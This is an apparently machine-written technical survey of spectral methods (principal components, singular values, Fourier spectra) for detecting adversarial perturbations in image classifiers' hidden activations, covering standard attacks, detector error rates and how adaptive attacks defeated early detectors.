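# Spectral signatures of adversarial perturbations in the hidden activations of neural networks

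## Adversarial examples, hidden activations and the meanings of "spectrum"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. For example, an attacker can take a photograph that the network correctly labels "panda" and shift the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, so that the network labels it as another animal. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that they could produce one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise has a much weaker effect. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified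 51% of them correctly. Theoretical work continues on how widespread this weakness is, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

A network computes thousands or millions of intermediate numbers, called hidden activations, between the input and the label. A perturbation that changes the label must change some of these numbers, but the change is hard to recognise because the activations of clean (unmanipulated) inputs also vary widely from one picture to the next. Researchers have looked for a recognisable trace in the "spectrum" of the activations since 2016, when the first detectors based on principal components appeared. By 2021 there were also detectors based on the Fourier spectrum of feature maps. In this literature, "spectrum" refers to at least four different computations, and a finding about one implies little about the others.

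### Perturbation budgets and five attacks

An adversarial example $x'$ is a clean input $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta = x' - x$. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the usual measures of the perturbation's size. The $L_0$ distance is the number of pixels that differ. The $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. The $L_\infty$ distance, or maximum norm, is the largest change to any single pixel value. None matches human perception exactly. A perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is a cap on one of these distances.

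The size of a perturbation depends heavily on the norm used to measure it. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. An $L_\infty$ budget of 0.03 lets an attacker change each value by up to about 8 of the 255 brightness levels, which is hard to see. If the attacker changes every value by the full amount, the perturbation has an $L_2$ norm of $0.03 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.66$.

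*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a small change to each pixel can have a large effect. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of $n$ inputs. A perturbation $\delta$ adds $w^\top \delta$ to that sum. If the attacker moves each input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $m = 0.01$ and $n = 3072$, the sum grows by about 0.92, roughly thirty times the change to each pixel. Under random noise, the contributions have random signs and cancel on average.

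The same reasoning gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let $J(x, y)$ be the loss, the number that training tries to make small for input $x$ with correct label $y$. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes one step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, so the attack spends its whole budget whether or not it needs to.

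Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into the basic iterative method (BIM). It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient after each, and clips the result so that no pixel strays more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value:

$$x'_{0} = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x'_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_t, y))\big\}.$$

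Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by one brightness level per step and allowed enough steps for the image to reach the maximum permitted perturbation.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure. The version that *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made standard starts from a random point inside the budget instead of from the clean image, and projects the result back into the allowed region after every step. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of five images and found that the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that other attacks using only the gradient of the loss would not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

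DeepFool works from the opposite end. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, asked for the smallest $L_2$ change that alters the label at all. For a linear two-class classifier $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, which decides by the sign of $f$, the answer is a formula: move straight to the boundary,

$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert_2^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (3, 4)$ and $f(x) = 1$, this gives $\delta = (-0.12, -0.16)$, a step of length 0.2. A deep network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear function at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to move the image just over the boundary. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, the average DeepFool perturbation was 0.0019 of the image's length. The figure for FGSM was 0.047, about 25 times as large, with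 the perturbation size set to the smallest value that fooled the network on 90% of images.

The Carlini–Wagner attack, in its common $L_2$ form, also looks for a small change, by solving

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the network's raw score for class $i$, before the scores are converted to probabilities, and $t$ is the class the attacker wants. The constant $c$ balances keeping the perturbation small against making the attack succeed, and a binary search finds a suitable value. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the score for class $t$ must exceed the next highest score. At $\kappa = 0$ the adversarial example only just crosses into the wrong class. A larger $\kappa$ makes the network more confident in its mistake but requires a larger perturbation. Two papers that report tests against "Carlini–Wagner"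 may therefore have used quite different inputs.

FGSM, BIM and PGD make perturbations whose size is roughly known and often larger than necessary, while DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner aim for roughly the smallest perturbation that fools the network. A detector that in effect measures perturbation size can therefore look excellent against the first three attacks and fail against the other two.

### From activations to matrices

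A simple layer multiplies the previous layer's output $h$ by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector and sets negative results to zero. Its activations form a list of $d$ numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, also called a channel, which is a two-dimensional grid of activations recording how strongly the filter responded at each position. A transformer, the architecture behind language models, holds one vector of activations for each token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in many vision models, a patch of an image.

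A network's structure does not determine how its hidden activations should be arranged for analysis. For example, a convolutional layer with 64 filters, each producing a 32 × 32 feature map from a CIFAR-10 image, yields 65,536 activations per image. Studies in the literature arrange such activations in all of the following ways.

| Object | Arrangement | Size in this example | What the spectrum describes |
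|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values over many inputs | one row per input | 1,000 × 65,536 for 1,000 images | a set of inputs |
| Singular values of one input's activations | channels by positions, or tokens by dimensions | 64 × 1,024 | one input |
| Fourier spectrum of a feature map | the grid as it stands | 32 × 32, for each of 64 filters | one input, one filter |
| Singular values of a weight matrix or Jacobian | a layer's outputs by its inputs | 65,536 × 3,072 for the Jacobian from pixels to this layer | the network |

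Apart from the Fourier spectrum, every row of the table rests on the singular value decomposition (SVD). Any real matrix $M$ factors as

$$M = U \Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of $U$, and likewise those of $V$, are perpendicular vectors of length one, and $\Sigma$ has non-zero entries only on its diagonal. Those entries, the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$, form the singular-value spectrum. Their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries of $M$, so the spectrum shows how the matrix's energy divides among directions. If one value dwarfs the rest, the rows are all close to multiples of a single pattern.

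### Singular values over many inputs

Suppose a layer has two units and four clean inputs give the activations (8, 8), (2, 2), (6, 4) and (4, 6). Subtract the mean, (5, 5), and stack the results as rows:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 \\ -3 & -3 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 6 and 2. The direction for 6 is $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, along which the two units rise and fall together. The direction for 2 is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, along which one unit rises as the other falls.

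Principal component analysis (PCA) is this calculation with a statistical reading. For $n$ centred rows the covariance matrix is

$$C = \frac{1}{n-1} X^\top X = V \,\frac{\Sigma^\top\Sigma}{n-1}\, V^\top,$$

so the columns of $V$ are the principal axes and the variance of the data along axis $i$ is $\sigma_i^2/(n-1)$. In the example the variances are 12 and 1.33. Conventions differ, which can confuse a reader who moves between papers. *Matrix Decomposition and Applications* (2022) puts observations in rows, as here, and reserves "principal component" for an input's coordinate along an axis. *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) puts observations in columns and uses the name for the axes themselves. The axes along which clean data vary least are the low-variance components. Some papers call them "later" or "larger" components, because they have larger index numbers.

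The tutorial also notes that PCA usually comes with the assumption that directions of large variance carry structure and directions of small variance carry noise, and it calls this assumption strong and sometimes incorrect. The low-variance directions are an obvious place to look for adversarial inputs, since clean data vary little along them.

The spectrum (6, 2), however, describes four inputs together and isn't enough to determine whether a fifth is adversarial. Adding one row to a matrix of thousands increases the sum of the squared singular values by only about that row's squared length. To judge a single input, a detector needs the axes as well as the singular values. Suppose a new input gives the activations (7, 3). Neither number is unusual, since both lie between the 2 and the 8 already seen. Subtracting the mean gives (2, −2), whose coordinate is 0 along the first axis and 2.83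 along the low-variance axis. The second coordinate is 2.45 standard deviations from the clean average and can be used as a score for that input. Experiments are needed to determine whether adversarial inputs reliably have large scores of this kind, because the spectrum of the clean set doesn't show this.

The same caution applies to claims about subspaces. *Subspace Defense* (2024) reports that the features of clean signals and adversarial perturbations each occupy a low-dimensional linear subspace, and that the two subspaces overlap minimally. An analyst who has both the clean and perturbed versions of an image can subtract one from the other to study the perturbation alone, but a deployed detector receives only the sum of the clean image and the perturbation.

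*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) also uses the term "spectral signatures", but for a method of finding poisoned examples in training data. That is a different problem from recognising a manipulated input to a trained network.

### Singular values of one input's activations

A matrix built from a single input avoids the difficulty, since its singular values belong to that input. Suppose two channels each have two positions, and a clean image gives

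$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{while the perturbed image gives}\qquad A' = \begin{pmatrix} 2.1 & 1.9 \\ 1.9 & 2.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $A$ are 4 and 0, and those of $A'$ are 4 and 0.2. Only the smaller value changes. Real clean images do not always have a second singular value near zero, so a detector would need a description of a normal spectrum to use this kind of change.

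Random matrix theory offers one. *EigenTrack* (2025), a method for spotting hallucinations and unfamiliar inputs in language and vision-language models, compares the spectrum of a model's activations with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix computed from pure, unstructured noise. For $N$ samples in $d$ dimensions with variance $\sigma^2$ and $q = d/N$, those eigenvalues fall between

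$$\lambda_- = \sigma^2(1 - \sqrt{q})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda_+ = \sigma^2(1 + \sqrt{q})^2.$$

With 1,000 dimensions, 4,000 samples and variance 1, the eigenvalues of noise alone range from 0.25 to 2.25, a ninefold spread. An uneven spectrum is therefore evidence of structure only if it departs from this baseline. According to *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026), unfamiliar inputs and contexts that induce hallucination add a few correlated directions that stand out from the noise. Evidence about these two conditions does not automatically apply to adversarial perturbations, which are a separate case.

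In language models, prompt length is another confounder. In a model with 4,000 dimensions, a 500-token prompt gives an activation matrix with at most 500 non-zero singular values, and a 50-token prompt gives at most 50. A detector that compares raw spectra could end up measuring the length of the text.

### The Fourier spectrum of a feature map

A Fourier transform rewrites a grid of numbers as a sum of waves. For an $N \times N$ grid $X$, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

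$$\mathcal{F}(X)(l, k) = \sum_{m=0}^{N-1} \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} X(m, n)\, e^{-2\pi i (lm + kn)/N},$$

with $l$ and $k$ each running from 0 to $N-1$. Every coefficient is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave and its phase gives the wave's position, that is, where the crests fall. The coefficient at (0, 0) is the sum of the grid. When $N$ is even, the coefficient at $(N/2, N/2)$ belongs to the finest checkerboard the grid can hold.

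The four numbers of $A'$ can also be read as one feature map on a 2 × 2 grid. The coefficient at (0, 0) is 8, the one at (1, 1) is 2.1 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 2.1 = 0.4, and the other two are zero, so the feature map is a constant plus a faint checkerboard. Swapping its two columns changes the coefficient at (1, 1) to −0.4, which leaves the magnitude the same but changes the phase from 0 to 180 degrees. When a coefficient is near zero, even a tiny change to it can shift its phase by any angle.

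Singular values don't depend on the order of a matrix's rows or columns, so shuffling an image's positions doesn't change the singular values of its channels-by-positions matrix. Shuffling can change the Fourier spectrum, which depends on which values are next to each other. For example, the row (1, −1, 1, −1) has all its energy at the highest frequency, while the reordered row (1, 1, −1, −1) has all its energy at the lowest non-zero frequency. Treated as a one-row matrix, each has the single singular value 2. A perturbation could change either spectrum without changing the other.

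In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) applied the Fourier transform to both input images and feature maps. It is also useful to distinguish these two spectra, because the network's layers discard negative values and shrink the grid. Both operations mix frequencies, so a fine ripple in the pixels may not be a fine ripple in a feature map ten layers later.

### Weight matrices and Jacobians

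A weight matrix has singular values too, and they measure how far it can stretch a change. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with singular values 3 and 1. A change of length 0.1 along (1, 1) leaves the layer with length 0.3. The same length along (1, −1) leaves with 0.1. An attacker would choose the direction (1, 1), whatever the input.

Szegedy and colleagues made this calculation, which they called spectral analysis, in the paper that introduced adversarial examples. They bounded the largest stretch of each layer in AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with bounds ranging from 2.75 in the first convolutional layer to 11 in the fifth. The product of the eight bounds allows a perturbation to grow by a factor of nearly 800,000. Actual inputs may never come close to this limit, because the most stretched output of one layer seldom lines up with the most sensitive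 direction of the next. They pointed out that small bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not prove that any exist.

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's activations with respect to the pixels, gives a more local measure. It describes how the layers up to that point together transform a very small change around one particular input. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, used a generalised kind of singular vector of such Jacobians to build one perturbation that fools a network on many different images. Weight and Jacobian spectra explain where a perturbation can grow, but they are properties of the network, or of the network near a point, and do not show whether anybody has tampered with the input.

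### Detectors, error rates and what the attacker knows

A detector is a rule or a second model that labels an input as clean or adversarial. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those that score above a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. Suppose three clean inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and three adversarial inputs score 3, 5 and 6. A threshold of 2.5 flags all three adversarial inputs and one of the three clean ones. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removes the false positive but misses the adversarial input that scored 3.

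The AUC is the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other as the threshold moves, so it doesn't depend on the choice of a threshold. It equals the probability that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one. In the example, the adversarial score is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.89; guessing gives 0.5. One detector that Harder and colleagues built on the Fourier magnitudes of CIFAR-10 images had an AUC of 0.997 against FGSM and 0.561 against Carlini–Wagner. Averaging over attacks would have hidden that the detector did little better than guessing against Carlini–Wagner.

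A detector can also have a high AUC and still be unusable. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, a false positive rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for every adversarial input. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested two detectors trained on examples of attacks and found that on CIFAR-10 a true positive rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%, which they considered a failure on its own.

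All these figures depend on what the attacker knows, and the same paper distinguishes three levels of knowledge. An attacker with zero knowledge does not know that a detector exists and attacks the classifier alone, which is called an unaware attack. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and training method, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. An attacker with perfect knowledge also has the detector's parameters. The last two can mount an adaptive attack, which targets the classifier and the detector together. With perfect knowledge, the attacker typically adds the detector's score to the quantity that the attack minimises, so that the attack searches for an input that the classifier mislabels and the detector scores as clean. With limited knowledge, the attacker trains a substitute on similar data, attacks that, and relies on transfer,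 the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another.

Carlini and Wagner run the tests in a fixed order. They begin with a strong attack by an attacker who is unaware of the detector. Any detector ought to catch this attack, and one that misses it has failed at every level of attacker knowledge. They next test an attacker with perfect knowledge. If that attack also fails, an attacker who knows less will do no better. The limited-knowledge test is therefore informative only for a detector that stops the unaware attacker but not the fully informed one.

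## 2016–2017: the first detectors, built on principal components

The earliest spectral detectors were based on the hypothesis that adversarial perturbations put unusual weight on the low-variance principal components, the directions along which clean data hardly vary. In 2016 and 2017, some researchers monitored these components for excess weight, first in the pixels and soon afterwards in the hidden activations. Others deleted the components so that an attacker could not use them.

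### The low-variance hypothesis

Part of the case is arithmetic. Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022), in *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, later set it out in a few lines. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of clean images along the principal axis $v_i$, and let $p_i$ and $p'_i$ be an image's coordinate on that axis before and after the attack. The perturbation $\delta$ changes the coordinate by $v_i^\top \delta$, which can never exceed the length of $\delta$. If the perturbation is independent of the image, then

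$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p'_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)} \;\leq\; 1 + \frac{\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

(The published ratio omits the square, but its derivation requires one.) For a perturbation of length 1, the bound is 1.01 along an axis with variance 100 and 101 along an axis with variance 0.01. The same perturbation could therefore fall within the natural variation along the first axis and far outside it along the second.

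This is only an upper bound. An attacker may choose a perturbation with no component along $v_i$, and real attacks depend on the image, so Cheng and colleagues measured the effect on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Along the axis of least variance, FGSM perturbations came much closer to the bound than Gaussian or uniform noise did.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, used the geometry of linear classifiers to explain why an attack should favour these directions more than noise does. If a flat boundary between two classes is tilted towards a direction in which the data have almost no variance, nearly every data point stays on its old side, so accuracy barely changes. In their example the data have variance 1 along one axis and $10^{-6}$ along the other, and increasing the tilt from 9 to 81 degrees reclassifies only 0.2% of the points.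 But for an image that lay one unit from the upright boundary, the same increase reduces the distance to the boundary from 0.99 to 0.16 units, and the shortest path across then runs almost entirely along the low-variance axis. Training can therefore leave the boundary very close to the data without visibly reducing accuracy. Tanay and Griffin saw this happen in linear classifiers when the penalty on large weights was too weak.

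*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) gives a simpler reason. A linear classifier multiplies each component by a weight. To have equal influence on the output, a component with a standard deviation of 0.1 needs a weight 100 times as large as a component with a standard deviation of 10. The most efficient attack makes the largest changes to the components with the largest weights, so here it mainly changes the low-variance component. Bhagoji and colleagues checked this on a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. After training on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, the SVM had large weights on many low-variance components, although the first principal component, which has the highest variance, had the largest weight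 of all.

Both arguments concern linear classifiers, and neither implies that an attack must use low-variance directions. When Tanay and Griffin attacked a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the perturbation looked roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, a coarse pattern that a person can see. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises a broader objection, citing a 2019 finding by Stutz and colleagues that adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, the region that natural data occupy, so leaving that region cannot fully explain them. Even so, *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) bases a detector for vision-language models on a version of the idea.

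A detector's reliability depends largely on whether attacks need the low-variance components. If the classifier relies on them, an attacker who avoids them must use a larger perturbation. But if the excess in those components is only a by-product of how attacks search, the attacker can easily remove it.

### Monitoring the pixels

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, looked for the excess in the input image itself. Their detector begins by whitening the image. It subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the training data, finds the image's coordinate along each principal axis, and divides by the standard deviation of clean data along that axis:

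$$z_i = \frac{v_i^\top (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i}}.$$

Over the training data, every whitened coefficient has variance 1, however small the original component was. The input (7, 3) from the earlier two-unit example becomes (0, 2.45). The detector then discards the early coefficients and computes one number from the rest:

$$s(x) = \mathrm{Var}(z_k, z_{k+1}, \dots, z_d).$$

"Variance" here can mean $\lambda_i$, the variance of one component across many clean images, or the score $s(x)$, the variance among the late coefficients of a single image. Late coefficients of 0.5, −1, 1 and −0.5 give a score of 0.63, and coefficients of 3, −4, 4 and −3 give 12.5. A tiny change to the pixels can cause such a jump. Along an axis where clean images have a standard deviation of 0.001, a shift of 0.004 moves the whitened coefficient by 4.

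Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this score on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 colour images. They created adversarial images with FGSM, using a step of 10 brightness levels out of 255, and with an iterative attack that used steps of one level and mildly penalised the length of the perturbation. They kept an adversarial image only if the network gave its randomly chosen target class a probability above 50%.

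| Data set | Coefficients used | AUC, FGSM | AUC, iterative attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 700th to 784th | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to 3,072nd | 1.000 | 0.928 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10,000th to 12,288th | 1.000 | 0.924 |

The perfect scores against FGSM are less impressive than they look, because a step of ten levels is a large perturbation and FGSM always uses the full step. On both sets of colour images, the AUC dropped when the attack took smaller steps. On MNIST, every FGSM digit scored more than ten billion standard deviations above the clean average, which is possible only if clean digits have practically no variance along the last components.

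Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector. They added two terms to the loss of the iterative attack that grow without limit as the score approaches one standard deviation above or below the clean average, which kept the search inside that band. The attack then produced no adversarial images on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They did not run this test on Tiny-ImageNet. The band is stricter than evasion requires, because a real attacker needs only to stay below the detector's threshold. If clean scores were normally distributed, about a third of clean images would themselves lie outside the band. The experiment therefore shows that one constrained search failed, not that no evasive image exists. They did not test DeepFool or Carlini–Wagner, the attacks that look for the smallest perturbation, and they warned that future attacks might bypass the detector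 completely.

The names for these components vary and can be confusing. Carlini and Wagner summarise the result as adversarial examples placing more weight on the "larger principal components", by which they mean those with the smallest variance. Bhagoji and colleagues use "largest" for those with the most variance. Elsewhere, the components with the smallest variance appear as "lower-ranked", "least significant" or "the tail".

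Later work on pixels supports the use of low-variance components, at least against attacks not designed to evade the detector. Cheng and colleagues trained anomaly detectors only on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on eight attacks. Detectors that used the 32 highest-variance coefficients did no better than chance on average, while those that used the 32 lowest-variance coefficients had an average AUC of 0.885. Adding a measure of how sharply the network's loss curves around the image raised the average to 0.949. The combined detector did much better against attacks with a fixed maximum-norm budget (0.999 or higher) than against DeepFool (0.846).

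*A general metric for identifying adversarial images* (Kumar, 2018) applied a similar idea to the singular values of one image. The method treats each colour channel as a matrix and adds up the squares of the singular values that are normally below 1% of the largest. It flags an image if this sum falls outside the middle 90% of the sums for clean images, which fixes the false positive rate at about 10%. Kumar tested it against FGSM, PGD and a variant with momentum. On MNIST, it caught every adversarial digit at perturbation budgets of 0.01 and above. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90% at a budget of 0.01 but only 78–81% at 0.3, which is surprising because the method looks for traces of the perturbation. It missed FGSM images with a budget of 0.0001, and Kumar did not test an adaptive attack.

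### Li and Li: from pixels to hidden layers

*Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (Li and Li, 2016) was the first paper to apply the idea to hidden activations. Li and Li studied VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They ran PCA on the activations of the first fully connected layer for 50,000 ImageNet images and for 4,000 adversarial examples. They made the adversarial examples with the attack that Szegedy and colleagues used in the paper that introduced such inputs. The attack uses L-BFGS, a general optimisation routine, to search for a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image a chosen label.

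On the first two principal axes, the adversarial examples were indistinguishable from clean images, except that they gathered nearer the centre. But on the 3,547th and 3,844th axes, clean activations were roughly normally distributed, while some adversarial examples lay 5 or even 10 standard deviations from the mean. Adversarial activations had a smaller spread than clean ones along the first 500 to 700 axes and a larger spread along the last 1,000 to 1,500.

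The shrinkage along the leading axes was a new finding, and the network's output showed a similar effect. Before conversion to probabilities, a clean image had on average about one class with a raw score above 20, while an adversarial image had 0.01. The network still reported more than 90% confidence in the wrong label, which is possible because the conversion depends only on differences between scores. With two classes, raw scores of 22 and 18 give probabilities of about 98% and 2%, and so do scores of 12 and 8. The attack had lowered the scores of all the classes, but it lowered the wrong label's score less than the others.

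A classifier that used the late principal components separated adversarial from clean images with more than 99% accuracy. Li and Li abandoned it because they reasoned that these components contribute almost nothing to the label, so an attacker who knew of the detector could erase the perturbation's trace in them and still keep the wrong label.

Later measurements in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2020) fit this reasoning. They applied PCA to the 512 final features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. A new classifier given only the first 9 components matched the full accuracy of 94.1%, while one given the other 503 reached 20.5%. FGSM examples nevertheless had a larger spread than clean images along the late components. These components are therefore appealing for detection because they carry a strong signal of tampering, but their weakness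 is that they carry hardly any information about the class.

Li and Li's replacement draws on statistics from many layers. A single vector of activations can't reveal a change in spread, but a convolutional layer offers a whole sample of vectors for each image, one for every position in its feature maps. Suppose the layer has $K$ filters and $n$ positions, and let $h_p$ be the list of $K$ activations at position $p$. The method finds the mean $m$, the axes $w_j$ and the standard deviations $s_j$ from clean training images, and then computes for the new image

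$$a_j = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{\lvert w_j^\top (h_p - m) \rvert}{s_j}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

Each $a_j$ is the image's average distance from the clean mean along axis $j$, in standard deviations. The method keeps these values for all the axes and adds the minimum, the maximum and three percentiles of each filter's activations, so a layer with 64 filters contributes 6 × 64 = 384 numbers.

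A cascade of linear SVMs, with one stage per convolutional layer, takes these statistics as input. If a stage classifies an input as clean, the cascade accepts that label and stops. Otherwise the input goes on to the next stage, which also receives the statistics from the earlier layers. The cascade therefore flags an input only if *every* stage flags it, and the fractions passed on at each stage multiply. If each of three stages passes on 98% of the adversarial inputs and 30% of the clean ones that reach it, the cascade flags 94% of all adversarial inputs and 2.7% of all clean ones. Carlini and Wagner instead describe the cascade as rejecting an input if *any* stage does. Under that rule false positives would accumulate from stage to stage, so the difference matters when comparing figures from the two papers.

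The training set contained 45,000 clean images and 2,000 L-BFGS examples, and the test set contained another 5,000 clean images and 2,000 L-BFGS examples. On AlexNet, the cascade reached an accuracy of 83.4% and an AUC of 0.907. On VGG-16, its accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 84.1% for the best single layer. Labelling every test input clean would give an accuracy of 71%, so the AUC is more informative. A supplementary test on DeepFool examples gave an AUC above 0.90 with a different network, ResNet-50, but that detector had also been trained on DeepFool examples.

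Li and Li reported one success on an attack that was absent from training. The AlexNet cascade classified images from an evolutionary algorithm with 97.3% accuracy. However, these images are unrecognisable to people, so they are not slight changes to a clean input, and their statistics differ greatly from those of photographs.

Li and Li rejected their best detector because an informed attacker could evade it, but they did not test its replacement, the cascade, against such an attacker. They argued that minima, maxima and percentiles block attacks that follow gradients. This argument is weak, because max-pooling layers also take maxima, and ordinary training computes gradients through them.

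### Discarding the low-variance components

Bhagoji and colleagues used principal components to defend a classifier rather than to detect adversarial inputs. They projected the training images onto the $k$ principal components with the most variance, trained a new classifier on the resulting $k$ numbers, and passed every later input through the same projection. A perturbation along a discarded component then has no effect on the label. On MNIST, 331 of the 784 components account for 99% of the variance, and the team reduced $k$ much further.

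They tested the defence against attackers with and without knowledge of it. With a linear SVM, $k = 80$ and a perturbation of $L_2$ length 0.5, attacks made against the original classifier succeeded against the defended one only 2% of the time, while an attacker who knew the projection succeeded 20% of the time. The results below are all for attackers with full knowledge.

| Classifier and data | Components kept | Attack and length | Success without defence | Success with defence | Clean accuracy, before and after |
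|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, MNIST | 80 | optimal, 0.5 | 99.0% | 19.8% | 91.5%, 90.6% |
| Linear SVM, phone sensors | 70 of 561 | optimal, 0.5 | 77.3% | 48.3% | 96.7%, 94.4% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units, MNIST | 40 | Carlini–Wagner, 1.0 | about 65% | 29.5% | 97.5%, 96.7% |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units, MNIST | 40 | Carlini–Wagner, 1.5 | about 90% | 63.8% | 97.5%, 96.7% |

The phone-sensor data are motion measurements from people walking, sitting or lying down. On MNIST, the projection made the linear SVM, where the argument about large weights applies directly, much more robust. It helped the small neural network modestly, raising the perturbation length needed to fool it on 90% of the digits from 1.5 to 2.16. It helped a convolutional network only marginally, and Bhagoji and colleagues suspected that the projection removes local detail that the convolutional layers need.

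A softer version, called anti-whitening, keeps all the components but multiplies each by a power of its standard deviation, the reverse of Hendrycks and Gimpel's whitening. It did slightly better than deletion. At a perturbation length of 1.5, a one-step gradient attack on the small network succeeded 34% of the time with anti-whitening, 39% with deletion and 72% with no defence.

These were the most demanding tests in the three papers, although they included no natural photographs. The results are also evidence against the strong form of the low-variance hypothesis. An attacker who knows the projection gains nothing by changing the discarded components, so the whole perturbation lies within the remaining 40, apart from the effect of limits on pixel values. A perturbation of length 1.5 still fools the small network on 64% of the digits. Attacks could use smaller perturbations when the low-variance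 components were available, but they did not depend on those components. Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner defeated all three methods.

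## 2017: stronger attacks and adaptive attacks defeat the first detectors

The attacks used to test the first detectors were designed only to change the network's final label. They changed the hidden activations as a by-product, so the anomalies that Hendrycks and Gimpel, and Li and Li, had found might have been avoidable. A 2015 paper had already shown that an attacker can target the hidden activations directly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors, including the three based on principal components.

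### Making one image's activations resemble another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, started from two natural images of different classes, a source $x_s$ and a guide $x_g$. They looked for a slightly altered source whose activations match the guide's. If $\phi_k(x)$ is the list of activations at layer $k$, the attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert \phi_k(x') - \phi_k(x_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x_s \rVert_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

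The objective contains no class label. The budget was usually 10 brightness levels out of 255.

Most of the experiments used Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, and its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 activations. Across 100 random pairs of ImageNet images, the network gave 95% of the altered images the guide's label and none the source's. The average distance between the altered image's activations and the guide's was 12% of the original distance between the source's and the guide's, and 71% of the altered images had the same three nearest neighbours as the guide.

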